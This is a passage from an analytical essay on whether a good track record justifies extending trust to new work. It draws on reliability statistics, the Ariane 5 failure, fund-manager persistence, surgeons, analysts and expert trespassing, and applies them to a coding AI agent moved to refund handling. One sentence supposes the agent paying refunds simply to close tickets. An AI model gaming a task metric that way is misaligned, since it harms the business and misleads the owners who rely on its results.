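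Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, think this is too strict. They argue that current practice tends to either count an old record in full or throw it away, and that both are mistakes. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the few prior beliefs they can defend and calculate the lowest confidence compatible with them. In their worked example, a self-driving car has a clean record from winter and is about to drive in summer. The assessors are 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because it has fewer hazardous situations. They also start out 80 percent sure that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season.

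With 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessors can be 84 percent confident that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 90 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. This gain depends on the belief that summer is no worse than winter, which came from weather and traffic data, not from the car's record. The software company's owner has no comparable reason to think that refunds are no harder for the agent than bug fixes.

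A run of successes can justify a good deal more of the same work. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, analyse the common practice of starting with a few vehicles and adding more as they prove safe. Assessors begin with some probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Each period without a failure raises that probability, since a faulty system would have been more likely to fail. The assessors then make the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty system fails, and calculate how much more operation they can allow at a given level of confidence.

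Assessors who start out 90 percent sure that the system is free of dangerous faults can be about 94 percent confident of no accidents, even over a period five times as long as the record. For the coding agent, this would mean 1,500 more clean tasks. The owner without prior beliefs had only even odds of 300 more, so nearly all of the difference comes from the starting belief, as Bishop and colleagues acknowledge. To be 95 percent confident over a period as long as the record, the assessors must start out 82 percent sure. For a period 100 times as long, they must start out 95 percent sure, so the record adds almost nothing to their confidence.

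The allowance is also measured in work, so it runs out sooner if the work speeds up. After one clean year, the allowance could last a fleet of constant size five more years, but a fleet that grows at a steady rate would use it up in about a year and a half. An owner who responds to a good record by running 20 copies of the agent will get through the 1,500 tasks 20 times as fast.

The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and that future demands have the same distribution as past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn, for instance, against using summer driving to predict performance in winter. They also assume that accidents are independent, which they consider a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. A single accident destroys all the confidence. If the software is updated often, the method applies only to the short periods between updates, unless the developers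 can show that an update makes the system no less safe.

It is hard to see how an AI agent could meet the starting condition, which is substantial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is plausible for simple machines in controlled places, such as a driverless truck in a mine. They don't expect it for self-driving cars on public roads, which rely on machine learning, and an agent that reads customers' messages is surely closer to the car. They also offer a version that starts from a very low failure rate instead of zero, but its predictions hold only for a limited amount of further work. Expanding in small steps is still sensible. Aviation can work this way, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). There is enough evidence at first to support a small fleet for six months, and six months without failures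 then provides evidence for the next six.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight because of software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both rockets had practically the same inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because on Ariane 4 this made it quicker to restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need the routine, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

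One of the routine's results depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this number into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and picked up horizontal speed much faster. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number was too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and broke up under the strain.

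The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this type of error, but protected only four, to save computing capacity. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody seems to have checked this belief against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. It also criticised the assumption that "previous use on Ariane 4" had validated the unit. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced corrections that included running the unit's electronics through simulations of real flight paths.

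Safety engineers still disagree about what the accident implies for statistics. In the 2013 email discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, one participant cited it as proof that hours of successful running can't show software to be safe. Another replied that the new flight values lay entirely outside the old range, which violates a basic condition of the statistical method. The reply is right about the method, but someone still has to check that condition. A longer record on Ariane 4 would not have helped, because the number would have fitted on every flight along the old path.

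### A record of what?

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two ways a forecast from past cases can go wrong. The sample may misrepresent the population it came from, a risk that the rule of three measures. Or the new case may not belong to that population, and no formula in this section measures that risk.

The owner can truthfully describe the 300 tasks as bug fixes in one program, as programming, or as office work done on a computer. Only the last description also covers refunds. Under it, the agent has 300 successes at the kind of work the owner wants to give it, and under the other two it has none. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, which can have different success rates, so the estimate depends on which class someone picks.

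The owner could choose the narrowest class that includes the new task, but narrow classes contain few results. Perhaps 12 of the 300 tasks involved code that processes payments, which seems closer to refunds than the rest. Twelve clean results show only that the failure rate is below about 22 percent. Even then, the owner would be assuming that the subject of the work matters more than, say, whether the agent has to judge a customer's honesty. Littlewood and Strigini had the same difficulty deciding whether software that lands an aircraft is similar to software that controls it in flight. They found obvious similarities between products, but no convincing way to measure how similar the products were.

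Results can sometimes help the owner decide how to group tasks. If an agent's failures are mostly in migrations, the owner has good reason to treat migrations as a separate class. A perfect record helps least, because it contains no failures to compare. The coding agent has done equally well on long and short tasks, old and new code, and clear and vague reports, so its 300 successes don't show which differences between tasks would matter. To decide whether refunds belong with the tasks it has done, the owner has to know something about refunds and about what makes a task hard for an agent.

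## Whether the records of human managers repeat and transfer

The argument for extending trust assumes that an agent's success came from its own stable ability and that the new task draws on that ability. Few AI agents have kept one job for years and then moved to another, but many people have, and researchers have followed fund managers, Wall Street analysts, surgeons, chief executives and salespeople as they did so. Some of these studies measure persistence, the tendency of people who do well in one period to do well at the same work in the next. Others measure transfer, the tendency of people who do well at one kind of work to do well at another.

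### Regression to the mean

The best performers of one year will probably do less well the next, even if nobody's ability has changed. The best results usually come from both ability and good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

To calculate its size, express each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Call the result z₁ in the first period and z₂ in the second. If the two have a correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, the best straight-line forecast is

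expected z₂ = r × z₁

Someone 2 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 98 percent of their peers, should be 2r standard deviations above average next time, where r is the correlation between the two results. If r is 0.3, that is 0.6 standard deviations, or ahead of about 73 percent. By the same rule, the worst performers should improve.

The size of r depends on how much luck there is in the results. If each result is a stable ability plus some fresh luck, then

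r = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of luck)

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. When ability and luck vary equally, r is 0.5. When the second result comes from a different job, r also has to be multiplied by the correlation between the two abilities, assuming luck matters equally in both jobs. With half the variance due to luck and a correlation of 0.4 between the abilities, r falls to 0.2. A low correlation between two jobs can therefore mean that the first record was mostly luck, that the second job needs something else, or both. Measuring persistence in the first job helps to tell these apart.

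The forecast starts from the average at the new job, which the old record doesn't include. Suppose agents like the software company's get 90 percent of refunds right on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If r is 0.3, an agent 2 standard deviations above average at fixing bugs should get about 92.4 percent of refunds right. If the average were 70 percent, the agent's record would still add only 2.4 points, for a forecast of 72.4 percent.

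Choosing the best performer from a large group makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 agents all have a true success rate of 95 percent and each does 100 tasks. The best of them will probably finish with 98 or 99 successes, but an owner who hires it for that record should expect 95 successes in its next 100 tasks.

### Funds that stay ahead

An investment fund's manager tries to do much the same thing every year, so funds are a natural place to check whether success repeats. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, ranks American funds against similar funds and counts how many leaders stay ahead. In the edition for year-end 2025, of the large-cap funds (those that buy shares in big companies) in the top half in 2021, 4.5 percent stayed there in each of the next four years. If every year were a coin toss, 6.25 percent would have done so. Ganti and colleagues take this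 as evidence that success tends to be luck.

In the same edition's three-year figures, however, 49 percent of the large-cap funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there for the next two years, about double the 25 percent expected by chance. The five-year shortfall is also small, with 15 of 334 funds staying in the top half where chance would give about 21. Mid-cap, small-cap and multi-cap funds all did slightly better than chance over five years, with between 6.6 and 9.8 percent staying in the top half. Ganti and colleagues work for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which sells index products that compete with actively managed funds, so the company benefits when active managers' success looks like luck. Their counts do include funds that later closed, which less careful studies leave out.

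Of the large-cap funds in the bottom half over 2020–2022, 58 percent were in the top half over 2023–2025, compared with 29 percent of the funds that had been in the top half. Luck alone would not produce so large a gap. A likelier explanation is that funds have lasting styles, such as preferring fast-growing companies or cheap ones, and that one style did better in the first period and another in the second. A fund's results can then get worse even if it keeps investing the same way. The coding agent's 300 successes may similarly be due in part to conditions that suited it, such as an engineer who writes unusually clear bug reports.

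High-yield bond funds were more consistent. Of 38 that were in the top quarter over 2016–2020, 47 percent were in the top quarter again over the next five years, nearly twice the 25 percent expected by chance.

About 23 percent of the worst-performing quarter of American share funds closed or merged within the following five years, compared with 10 percent of the best-performing quarter. Ganti and colleagues describe this as performance persisting at the bottom, which seems too strong, because owners decide to close a fund in response to its record, and nobody knows how the closed funds would have performed.

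### Records that arrive too late

Private equity firms raise a fund from investors, use it to buy companies and return the proceeds over a decade or longer. Buyout funds mostly buy established companies, while venture capital funds invest in young ones. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) studied 929 American buyout funds and 1,408 venture funds, using cash flows from investors' own records, which avoids the risk that managers report only their successes. The study measured each fund by its public market equivalent, which is above 1 if investors did better than they would have by putting the same money into the S&P 500 share index at the same times.

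Judged by their funds' final results, successful firms were more likely than others to succeed again. When a firm's previous buyout fund finished in the top quarter of funds raised that year, its next fund was also in the top quarter 35 percent of the time. For venture capital, the figure was 45 percent. But investors don't know the final results when they choose a fund, because firms usually raise the next fund three to five years into the life of the current one, when most of its investments are still unsold. Harris and colleagues therefore ranked the previous funds again, using only the results available when the firm was raising its next fund.

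| Previous fund's rank | Next buyout fund, ranked on final results | Next buyout fund, ranked at fundraising | Next venture fund, ranked on final results | Next venture fund, ranked at fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 1.29 | 1.19 | 2.22 | 1.81 |
| Second quarter | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Third quarter | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 1.01 |

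The numbers are the next fund's average public market equivalent. For buyouts, most of the pattern disappears when the ranking uses only information investors had at the time. Among buyout funds raised after 2000, 23 percent reached the top quarter when the firm's previous fund was in the bottom quarter at fundraising, compared with 24 percent when the previous fund was in the top quarter. The pattern remained for venture capital, though it was weaker after 2000.

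The early results were unreliable partly because they included estimates of what unsold companies were worth. Only 54 percent of the buyout funds that were in the top quarter when their firm was raising its next fund finished there. Firms also tend to avoid raising money when their current fund looks bad. The previous fund was in the bottom quarter at fundraising in only 10 percent of the later buyout cases.

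Buyout firms may well differ in ability, since their final results persisted somewhat, but the difference doesn't show in time to be useful. An owner who judges a refund agent after a month could have the same problem, because some wrongly refused customers complain later and some never do. A vendor who decides when to publish an agent's results can also pick a time when they look good.

A venture firm's successive funds sometimes invest in the same company, so one big success could lift both and explain the venture results. Harris and colleagues tested this by comparing each fund with the one two before it, where such overlap is much rarer. They still found that performance persisted in venture capital but not in buyouts. They suggest that venture firms' skills and contacts are harder to copy, and that venture firms were more disciplined about not raising too much money. Buyout firms may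 have learned from each other until few had an advantage.

If that is right, a fund's returns may persist only weakly even when its managers have stable skill, because competition can remove the profit from that skill. Investors who insisted on a track record would also have missed some of the better funds, since the first funds in a buyout series averaged 1.25, better than any of the groups ranked at fundraising.

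### The same job in new surroundings

Fund managers who change firms keep their ability but leave behind their colleagues, research tools and the old firm's way of working. *Fund Managers Switching Firms* (Caquineau, 2023), a study by the investment research company Morningstar, followed 518 managers in Europe and the United States who had run a fund for at least three years before and after such a move. It measured their results by alpha, a fund's yearly return, before fees, beyond what its exposure to its market would explain. Managers' results at the old firm explained less than 2 percent of the variation in their results at the new one. Over three years the correlation was about 0.1, so a manager 2 standard deviations above average before the move should be only about 0.2 above average afterwards.

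Over five years, managers from the top quarter averaged an alpha of 1.19 percent at their new firm, slightly below the 1.22 percent average for everyone who moved. Managers from the bottom quarter improved. Regression to the mean predicts both the top managers' decline and the bottom managers' improvement. Fund results also often fail to persist within one firm, so the study doesn't show that moving did any harm. The movers' average alpha rose from 0.67 to 1.36 percent in their first three years, perhaps because their new funds were about 30 percent smaller and so easier to manage well.

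The study also shows how missing cases can make a record look better than it is. Among managers who beat their market over five years at their old firm and then completed five years at the new one, 67 percent beat it again. But 140 of the 335 managers with five-year records at their old firm never completed five years at the new one. Caquineau calculates that including them lowers the success rate to 35 percent. That figure is probably too low, because some of them may have left for reasons other than poor results.

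Stock analysts, who study companies and advise investors on their shares, gave clearer evidence that surroundings matter. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately and were still doing worse at least five years later. The size of the decline depended on where they went and with whom:

- Analysts who moved to a weaker firm, or who moved without any colleagues, had the largest declines.
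- Those who moved between equally strong firms did worse for two years.
- Those who moved to a stronger firm, or who brought teammates, had no significant decline in the short or long term.

Regression to the mean would lower star analysts' performance wherever they went, since they became stars by doing unusually well, but it wouldn't by itself make the decline differ between types of move. Those differences could still come from which analysts make each move, because strong firms may be good at spotting the analysts whose success was least due to luck. Groysberg, Nanda and Prats (2007), in *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?*, found that stars were more likely than other analysts to start their own businesses, so the analysts who leave a bank aren't a random sample of its analysts.

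In IESE Insight's *Transferable skills?*, Groysberg attributes much of a star's success to the organisation and to the star's contacts inside it. Women were an exception and often continued to do well after a move. He explains that they had learned to rely less on internal networks that men often dominated, and that they chose new employers more carefully, looking for a good fit as well as more pay. The first reason supports his account of stars' success, while the second illustrates how the choice of move can affect the results.

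According to *When stars migrate do they still perform like stars* in MIT Sloan Management Review, brokers who serve individual customers can keep up their performance at a new firm more easily than salespeople who serve large institutions, because the institutional salespeople more often work in teams.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Researchers who follow people from one employer to the next have to separate the effects of the move from everything else that changed over the same years. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, avoided much of this difficulty by studying surgeons who worked at several hospitals at once. Their data covered more than 38,000 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average three-month period, about 30 percent of the surgeons operated at more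 than one hospital. The nurses, technicians and equipment usually did not move with them.

Surgeons who do more operations tend to lose fewer patients. Huckman and Pisano tested whether this benefit follows surgeons from one hospital to another. They estimated each patient's risk of death using the patient's condition and separate counts of the surgeon's recent operations at that hospital and elsewhere. About 18 more operations per quarter at the same hospital went with a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower, where the typical predicted rate was 1.8 percent. Operations at other hospitals made almost no difference. The results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the past death rates of the surgeon and the hospital.

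Huckman and Pisano considered two explanations. A surgeon who often works with the same team may become familiar with its habits, or a hospital may give its busiest surgeons the best staff because they bring in so much money. To separate the two, they added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to their analysis as a rough measure of influence. Operations at the same hospital still mattered, which suggests that familiarity plays a part. But the gap between the effects of operations there and operations elsewhere was no longer statistically reliable, since a gap that large would appear by chance about 13 percent of the time.

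The effect of splitting operations between hospitals was also fairly modest. Huckman and Pisano estimate that Pennsylvania would have had about 12 fewer deaths a year, out of roughly 600, if every surgeon who worked at several hospitals had moved all their operations to their main one. The difference was much larger for one surgeon, who lost 0.7 percent of patients at one hospital and 6.8 percent at another, but Huckman and Pisano picked this example for its contrast, and the higher rate represents about five deaths in 74 operations.

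Shroyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger study, *Single Versus Multi-Center Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes*, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from patients' conditions across more than 540,000 planned first-time bypass operations. Surgeons who worked at one hospital had 0.97 deaths for every expected death, and surgeons who worked at several had 1.06. For those who worked at several, the ratio was 1.01 at their main hospital and 1.17 at the others.

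We can't tell from these ratios why the surgeons did worse away from their main hospital. The other hospitals may have had weaker staff or facilities, which would raise death rates for any surgeon there. Whatever the reason, a patient who chose a surgeon based on results at the main hospital would be somewhat too optimistic about an operation elsewhere. But if the expected death rate were 2 percent, the difference between the two ratios would be about three extra deaths per 1,000 operations, so most of the surgeons' competence evidently carried over to the other hospitals.

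Part of a surgeon's record seems to depend on the surgeon rather than the hospital. *Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection* examined British operations to repair a tear in the body's main artery. It separated the effects of surgeons and hospitals after adjusting for patients' risk and for how many operations each performed. A surgeon one standard deviation worse than average raised the odds of death by about 58 percent, and a hospital one standard deviation worse raised them by about 43 percent. It found no differences due to the anaesthetist.

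### Moving up or branching out

Analysts and surgeons who change workplaces still do largely the same work. Private equity firms sometimes try something different, as when a buyout firm starts a separate series of funds with a new strategy. Harris and colleagues compared funds in these later styles with the core funds on which firms had built their reputations. The later-style buyout funds had an average public market equivalent of 0.88, compared with 1.16 for all buyout funds with a recorded predecessor. They still did worse after allowing for the previous fund's results, growth in fund size and the years in which the firms raised the money. In venture capital the averages were almost the same, at 1.45 for later-style funds and 1.42 overall.

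These averages rest on only 25 later-style buyout funds and 22 venture funds. The partners who run a new style may also not be the ones who ran the core funds. The buyout result is therefore mainly a reason to be wary of trusting a firm's name in a new line of business, and weaker evidence about whether one person's skill transfers. A company that launches a refund agent under the same brand as its successful coding agent is similarly asking customers to trust the brand on a different kind of work.

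Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria studied 20 General Electric executives who went on to lead other companies. According to Adam Smith, Esq., a website about law firm management, the researchers classed each executive as a cost-cutter, a grower or a manager of cyclical businesses, and checked whether the new company needed that kind of leader. The nine companies with a match had share returns 14.1 percent a year above expectations, while the eleven mismatches fell short by 39.8 percent a year. John Trani, for instance, had led GE's plastics business through a long period of growth before taking over Stanley Works, a toolmaker with flat sales that needed to control its costs. Three years later, its returns were 10 percent a year below expectations.

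A few extreme cases could produce a gap that wide between groups of nine and eleven, and accounts of the study differ on how large the losses were. Seeing a company do badly also makes it easier to decide that its executive was a poor match. The general idea is plausible, but the study can't establish how much a good match is worth.

Larger studies of chief executives suggest that experience in a seemingly similar job can be a poor guide to performance in the next one. Hamori (2015) found that companies performed worse under chief executives who had already held the top job elsewhere than under first-timers, even when the earlier company was in the same or a related industry, or was similar in size. Bragaw and Misangyi (2015) examined 654 changes of chief executive in the United States between 2001 and 2004, and likewise concluded that shareholders tend not to gain from hiring an experienced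 chief executive, although experienced ones were paid more. They add that the industry and company in which the executive gained that experience can reduce the disadvantage.

One possible explanation is that companies in trouble prefer experienced leaders, who then get blamed for problems they inherited. However, MIT Sloan Management Review (2013) reports no significant difference in earlier financial performance between companies that chose experienced chief executives and those that chose inexperienced ones. It is harder to rule out an explanation based on which executives move. Jenter and Cziraki's *The Market for CEOs* reports that only 3 percent of chief executive appointments at large American companies involved hiring away another company's chief executive, while more than 80 percent went to insiders. People who make such an unusual move may differ from other chief executives in ways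 that financial records don't capture.

Sales teams offer a much larger sample and a cleaner measure of success. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, followed 38,843 sales workers at 131 American companies, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager between 2005 and 2011. The Peter Principle is the idea that organisations promote people for being good at their current job until they reach one they are bad at. Benson and colleagues judged each new manager by how much they raised their team's sales, after adjusting for differences between team members and for the company's overall sales that month.

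*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), the three economists' summary of their study, published by Naked Capitalism, reports that someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15 percent more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among those who became managers, having sold twice as much before promotion was associated with a 7.5 percent smaller contribution to the team's sales.

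The negative relation between sales and managerial performance could arise even if sales skill had no effect on management. Companies usually promote a weak seller only if they see some other promise in them, so the weak sellers who become managers are an unusually talented group. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline promotions, the ones that happened only because a company was promoting many people that month. The strong sellers promoted this way still made worse managers than the weak ones, which suggests that companies had set a lower bar for strong sellers. Benson and colleagues also found that regression to the mean did not explain the result.

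Shared sales credit was a more useful part of the workers' records. Those who had shared credit with more colleagues tended to become better managers, although companies didn't consistently promote them. Benson and colleagues estimate that choosing purely for management ability would have made the average new manager's contribution 30 percent higher. Companies may have accepted this loss knowingly, because the hope of promotion encourages everyone else to sell.

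### What applies to software agents

That reason for promoting the best performer mostly doesn't apply to an AI agent. The coding agent presumably doesn't fix bugs more carefully in the hope of getting to pay refunds, and other agents won't be discouraged if it is passed over. The owner can ignore rewards and consider only which parts of the record predict success at refunds. How the agent handled vague or contradictory bug reports may matter more than its overall success rate, just as sharing credit predicted how well a salesperson would manage better than total sales did.

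Most agents' work has no clear counterpart to market competition. A fund's strategy stops paying when enough rivals copy it, but a bug fix works just as well if other companies' agents can fix the same bug. So the low persistence of fund returns is a poor guide to how an agent will do on more of the same work. Agents that trade or bid against each other are an exception, and a refund agent may partly be one too, since dishonest customers can learn which stories get refunds.

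Luck should also matter less for agents with long records. Suppose agents' true success rates average 95 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If each agent does 100 tasks, luck adds a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and two such records from the same agents would correlate at about 0.46. With 1,000 tasks each, the correlation rises to about 0.89. Very few fund managers ever have a thousand clear, independent results. However long the record, though, transfer is limited by how closely the two abilities are related. If ability at fixing bugs and ability at handling refunds correlate at 0.3, a record of bug fixes can't correlate with refund results by more than 0.3.

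The findings about surroundings probably apply most directly to AI agents. An agent relies on its tools, instructions and reviewers much as an analyst relies on a firm or a surgeon on a hospital. The coding agent has worked with a test suite that catches many of its mistakes, an engineer who reads every change and perhaps stored notes about one program. In the refund queue it would lose the tests and the engineer, and its notes would be of little use. That resembles an analyst moving alone to a weaker firm, the kind of move that hurt performance most. Keeping the same reviewer for the first few hundred refunds would be closer to moving with a teammate.

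People also choose their moves, so researchers struggled to separate the effect of a new firm from the kind of person who goes there. An agent's owner can avoid this problem because an agent, unlike a surgeon, can repeat last year's work under different conditions. The owner can run the agent on the same old bug reports with and without its usual tests, keeping everything else about it the same. If the success rate falls from 99 percent with the tests to 85 percent without them, the tests account for the 14-point difference.

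## Experts who judge outside their field

A good track record would be safer to rely on for unfamiliar tasks if whoever earned it could tell where their ability ended. A coding agent assigned to process refunds could then handle the ones it understood and pass the rest to a person. Human experts often fail at this. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers' studies found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

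### What counts as trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for passing judgment in a field where one lacks competence, as Pauling did. On this account, experts have enough evidence to answer their field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser lacks the other field's evidence, its skills or both. Looking into another field's questions is often fine, but holding confident answers to them is not.

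The boundary is less obvious when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields, which Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. To explain the dinosaurs' extinction, for example, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A refund request can be hybridized too. If a customer says the software deleted their files, the coding agent may be the best judge of whether it did, but what the company owes the customer depends on its refund policy and perhaps on consumer law.

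Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they lack some of what a question requires should become less confident in their answer, unless they have good reason to think the gap doesn't matter. He considers three reasons. The other field might have nothing useful to contribute, as he believes is true of astrology, but outsiders are poor judges of whether a field is worthless. The expert's own evidence might settle the question, but then it is hard to explain why everyone else is still arguing. Or the expert's skills might transfer, as the agent's do according to the third premise of the argument for extending trust.

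In a 1941 experiment described by Ballantyne, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, and one group first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, that group needed fewer shots to hit it. But the new task was almost the same as the old one, and larger changes often prevent people from applying what they learned. For example, Brazilian children who calculated correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

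People also use skills on problems where those skills don't apply. Researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters answered with a number. A coding agent handling customer complaints would make a similar mistake if it treated every complaint as a fault to fix and paid the refund because that closes the ticket.

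Ballantyne concludes that a good record in one field is little reason to assume success in another. A classical pianist who claims to play jazz, for example, should demonstrate it by playing some. But a record in a related field can still be some evidence of competence. In one study he cites, historians who didn't specialise in American history interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington less well than those who did, but better than high school students.

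He advises experts to learn the other field, answer only the part of the question within their own field, or test their answer on a colleague who knows the other field.

### Useful outsiders and misleading ones

Some critics think Ballantyne makes too much of boundaries. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to assign an area of knowledge to one group of people, and complains that Ballantyne ignores the good that outsiders do. One of Ballantyne's own examples illustrates this good. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger felt obliged to explain, in the preface to a 1944 book, why he was writing about biology. The book later inspired James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA. Famous successes like this don't show how often outsiders are right, because people forget most of the failures.

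*Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that whether experts should speak outside their field depends on the problem. They should normally defer to specialists on vaccination, but the coronavirus pandemic was unusual enough that they may have had a duty to speak up. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley also think that judging outside one's field is defensible more often than most philosophers allow, provided that the person has a good sense of how and to whom to defer. For an agent, the equivalent would be knowing which cases to hand over and which person to ask.

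Other critics agree that trespassing is a problem but disagree about why. Ballantyne's argument applies to experts who realise that they have left their field. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, wants an explanation that also covers experts who don't realise it, and that ties the problem to their being experts. An engineer who argues about politics at a family dinner causes little concern, because few people treat an engineering degree as a reason to agree. Pauling's Nobel Prizes, however, did give people a reason to listen to him about vitamins.

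Mikkel Gerken argues that if listeners could mistake an outsider's opinion for expert testimony, the speaker should tell them it isn't. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, thinks a disclaimer is not enough in court, where expert witnesses should not make claims outside their expertise.

Satta's main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988. The state charged Weeks with attempted murder, which required an act that could have killed the guard. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but two people testified as HIV experts that spitting could infect someone. One was a psychologist with no medical training, and the other was an orthopaedic surgeon who had started reading about AIDS independently. A defence witness who ran an HIV research programme contradicted them, but the jury convicted Weeks and the appeals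 court upheld the verdict. The two outsiders' testimony may not have decided the case, since an infectious diseases doctor also told the jury that the risk was low but "certainly not zero".

A trust score published without a list of the tasks it is based on can mislead in the same way, because readers may assume it covers work the agent has never done.

### Feeling like an expert

Ballantyne attributes trespassers' confidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. Experiments on overclaiming, or claiming to know things that don't exist, suggest that feeling knowledgeable makes this overconfidence worse.

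In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about personal finance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 participants also rated their knowledge of 15 financial terms, including three the researchers had invented, such as "fixed-rate deduction". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they really knew.

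Some participants might have overclaimed to show off, so the researchers warned participants in a later experiment that some terms were fake. Fradera (2015) reports in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* that the warning made people more cautious in general, but those who felt expert still overclaimed more than the others.

The most informative experiment randomly assigned participants to take an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Success on the easy quiz made people feel that they knew more about American geography without teaching them anything, and they were then more likely than the others to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. An owner who watches an agent close hundreds of easy tickets may become overconfident in it in a similar way, although the experiment tested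 only what people believed about themselves.

Despite Fradera's title, the result is about people who feel expert, whether or not they are. The effect was also specific to the subject. For example, people who felt expert in biology overclaimed in biology. The experiments therefore better explain why people overreach at the edges of their own subject than why a chemist would take up medicine.

### Forecasting at home and away

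The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years comparing experts' political and economic forecasts with what happened. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. For a typical question, experts gave the probability of each of three outcomes, such as low, medium or high economic growth, according to Collins's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book about the study. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't.

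Tetlock's experts did barely better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and worse than a simple rule that recent trends would continue. They were no more accurate in their own specialty than outside it, but this doesn't show that their expertise transferred well, because it gave them so little advantage even within their specialty. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's conclusion that the predictive value of extra knowledge falls off "disconcertingly quickly".

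According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, people who forecast well in their own area also did so outside it. The better forecasters were mostly "foxes", who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas, rather than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds 59 percent as much as they should have under probability theory, and hedgehogs only 19 percent as much. How people weighed evidence seems to have mattered more than how much they knew about the subject.

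The study may underrate experts. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the experts were promised anonymity and had little incentive to do their best. Collins adds that the questions were hard and that the fixed set of answers helped anyone who guessed.

From 2011 to 2013, the American intelligence community sponsored a later tournament that did reward accuracy. It asked more than 200 questions on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Each year Tetlock's team put the top 2 percent of its forecasters into elite groups. These "superforecasters" didn't regress toward the average at all from one year to the next. Some experts had predicted that they would, as most star fund managers do, because they had just been lucky. Their new teammates and the flattering title may have helped them stay accurate, and Tetlock and colleagues leave open how much.

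The forecasts covered different subjects, but each put a probability on an event that would clearly happen or not by a certain date. Success at this across many subjects is a good reason to expect success in another. An agent that has fixed three hundred bugs in a single program has passed a much narrower test.

### Regular work and honest feedback

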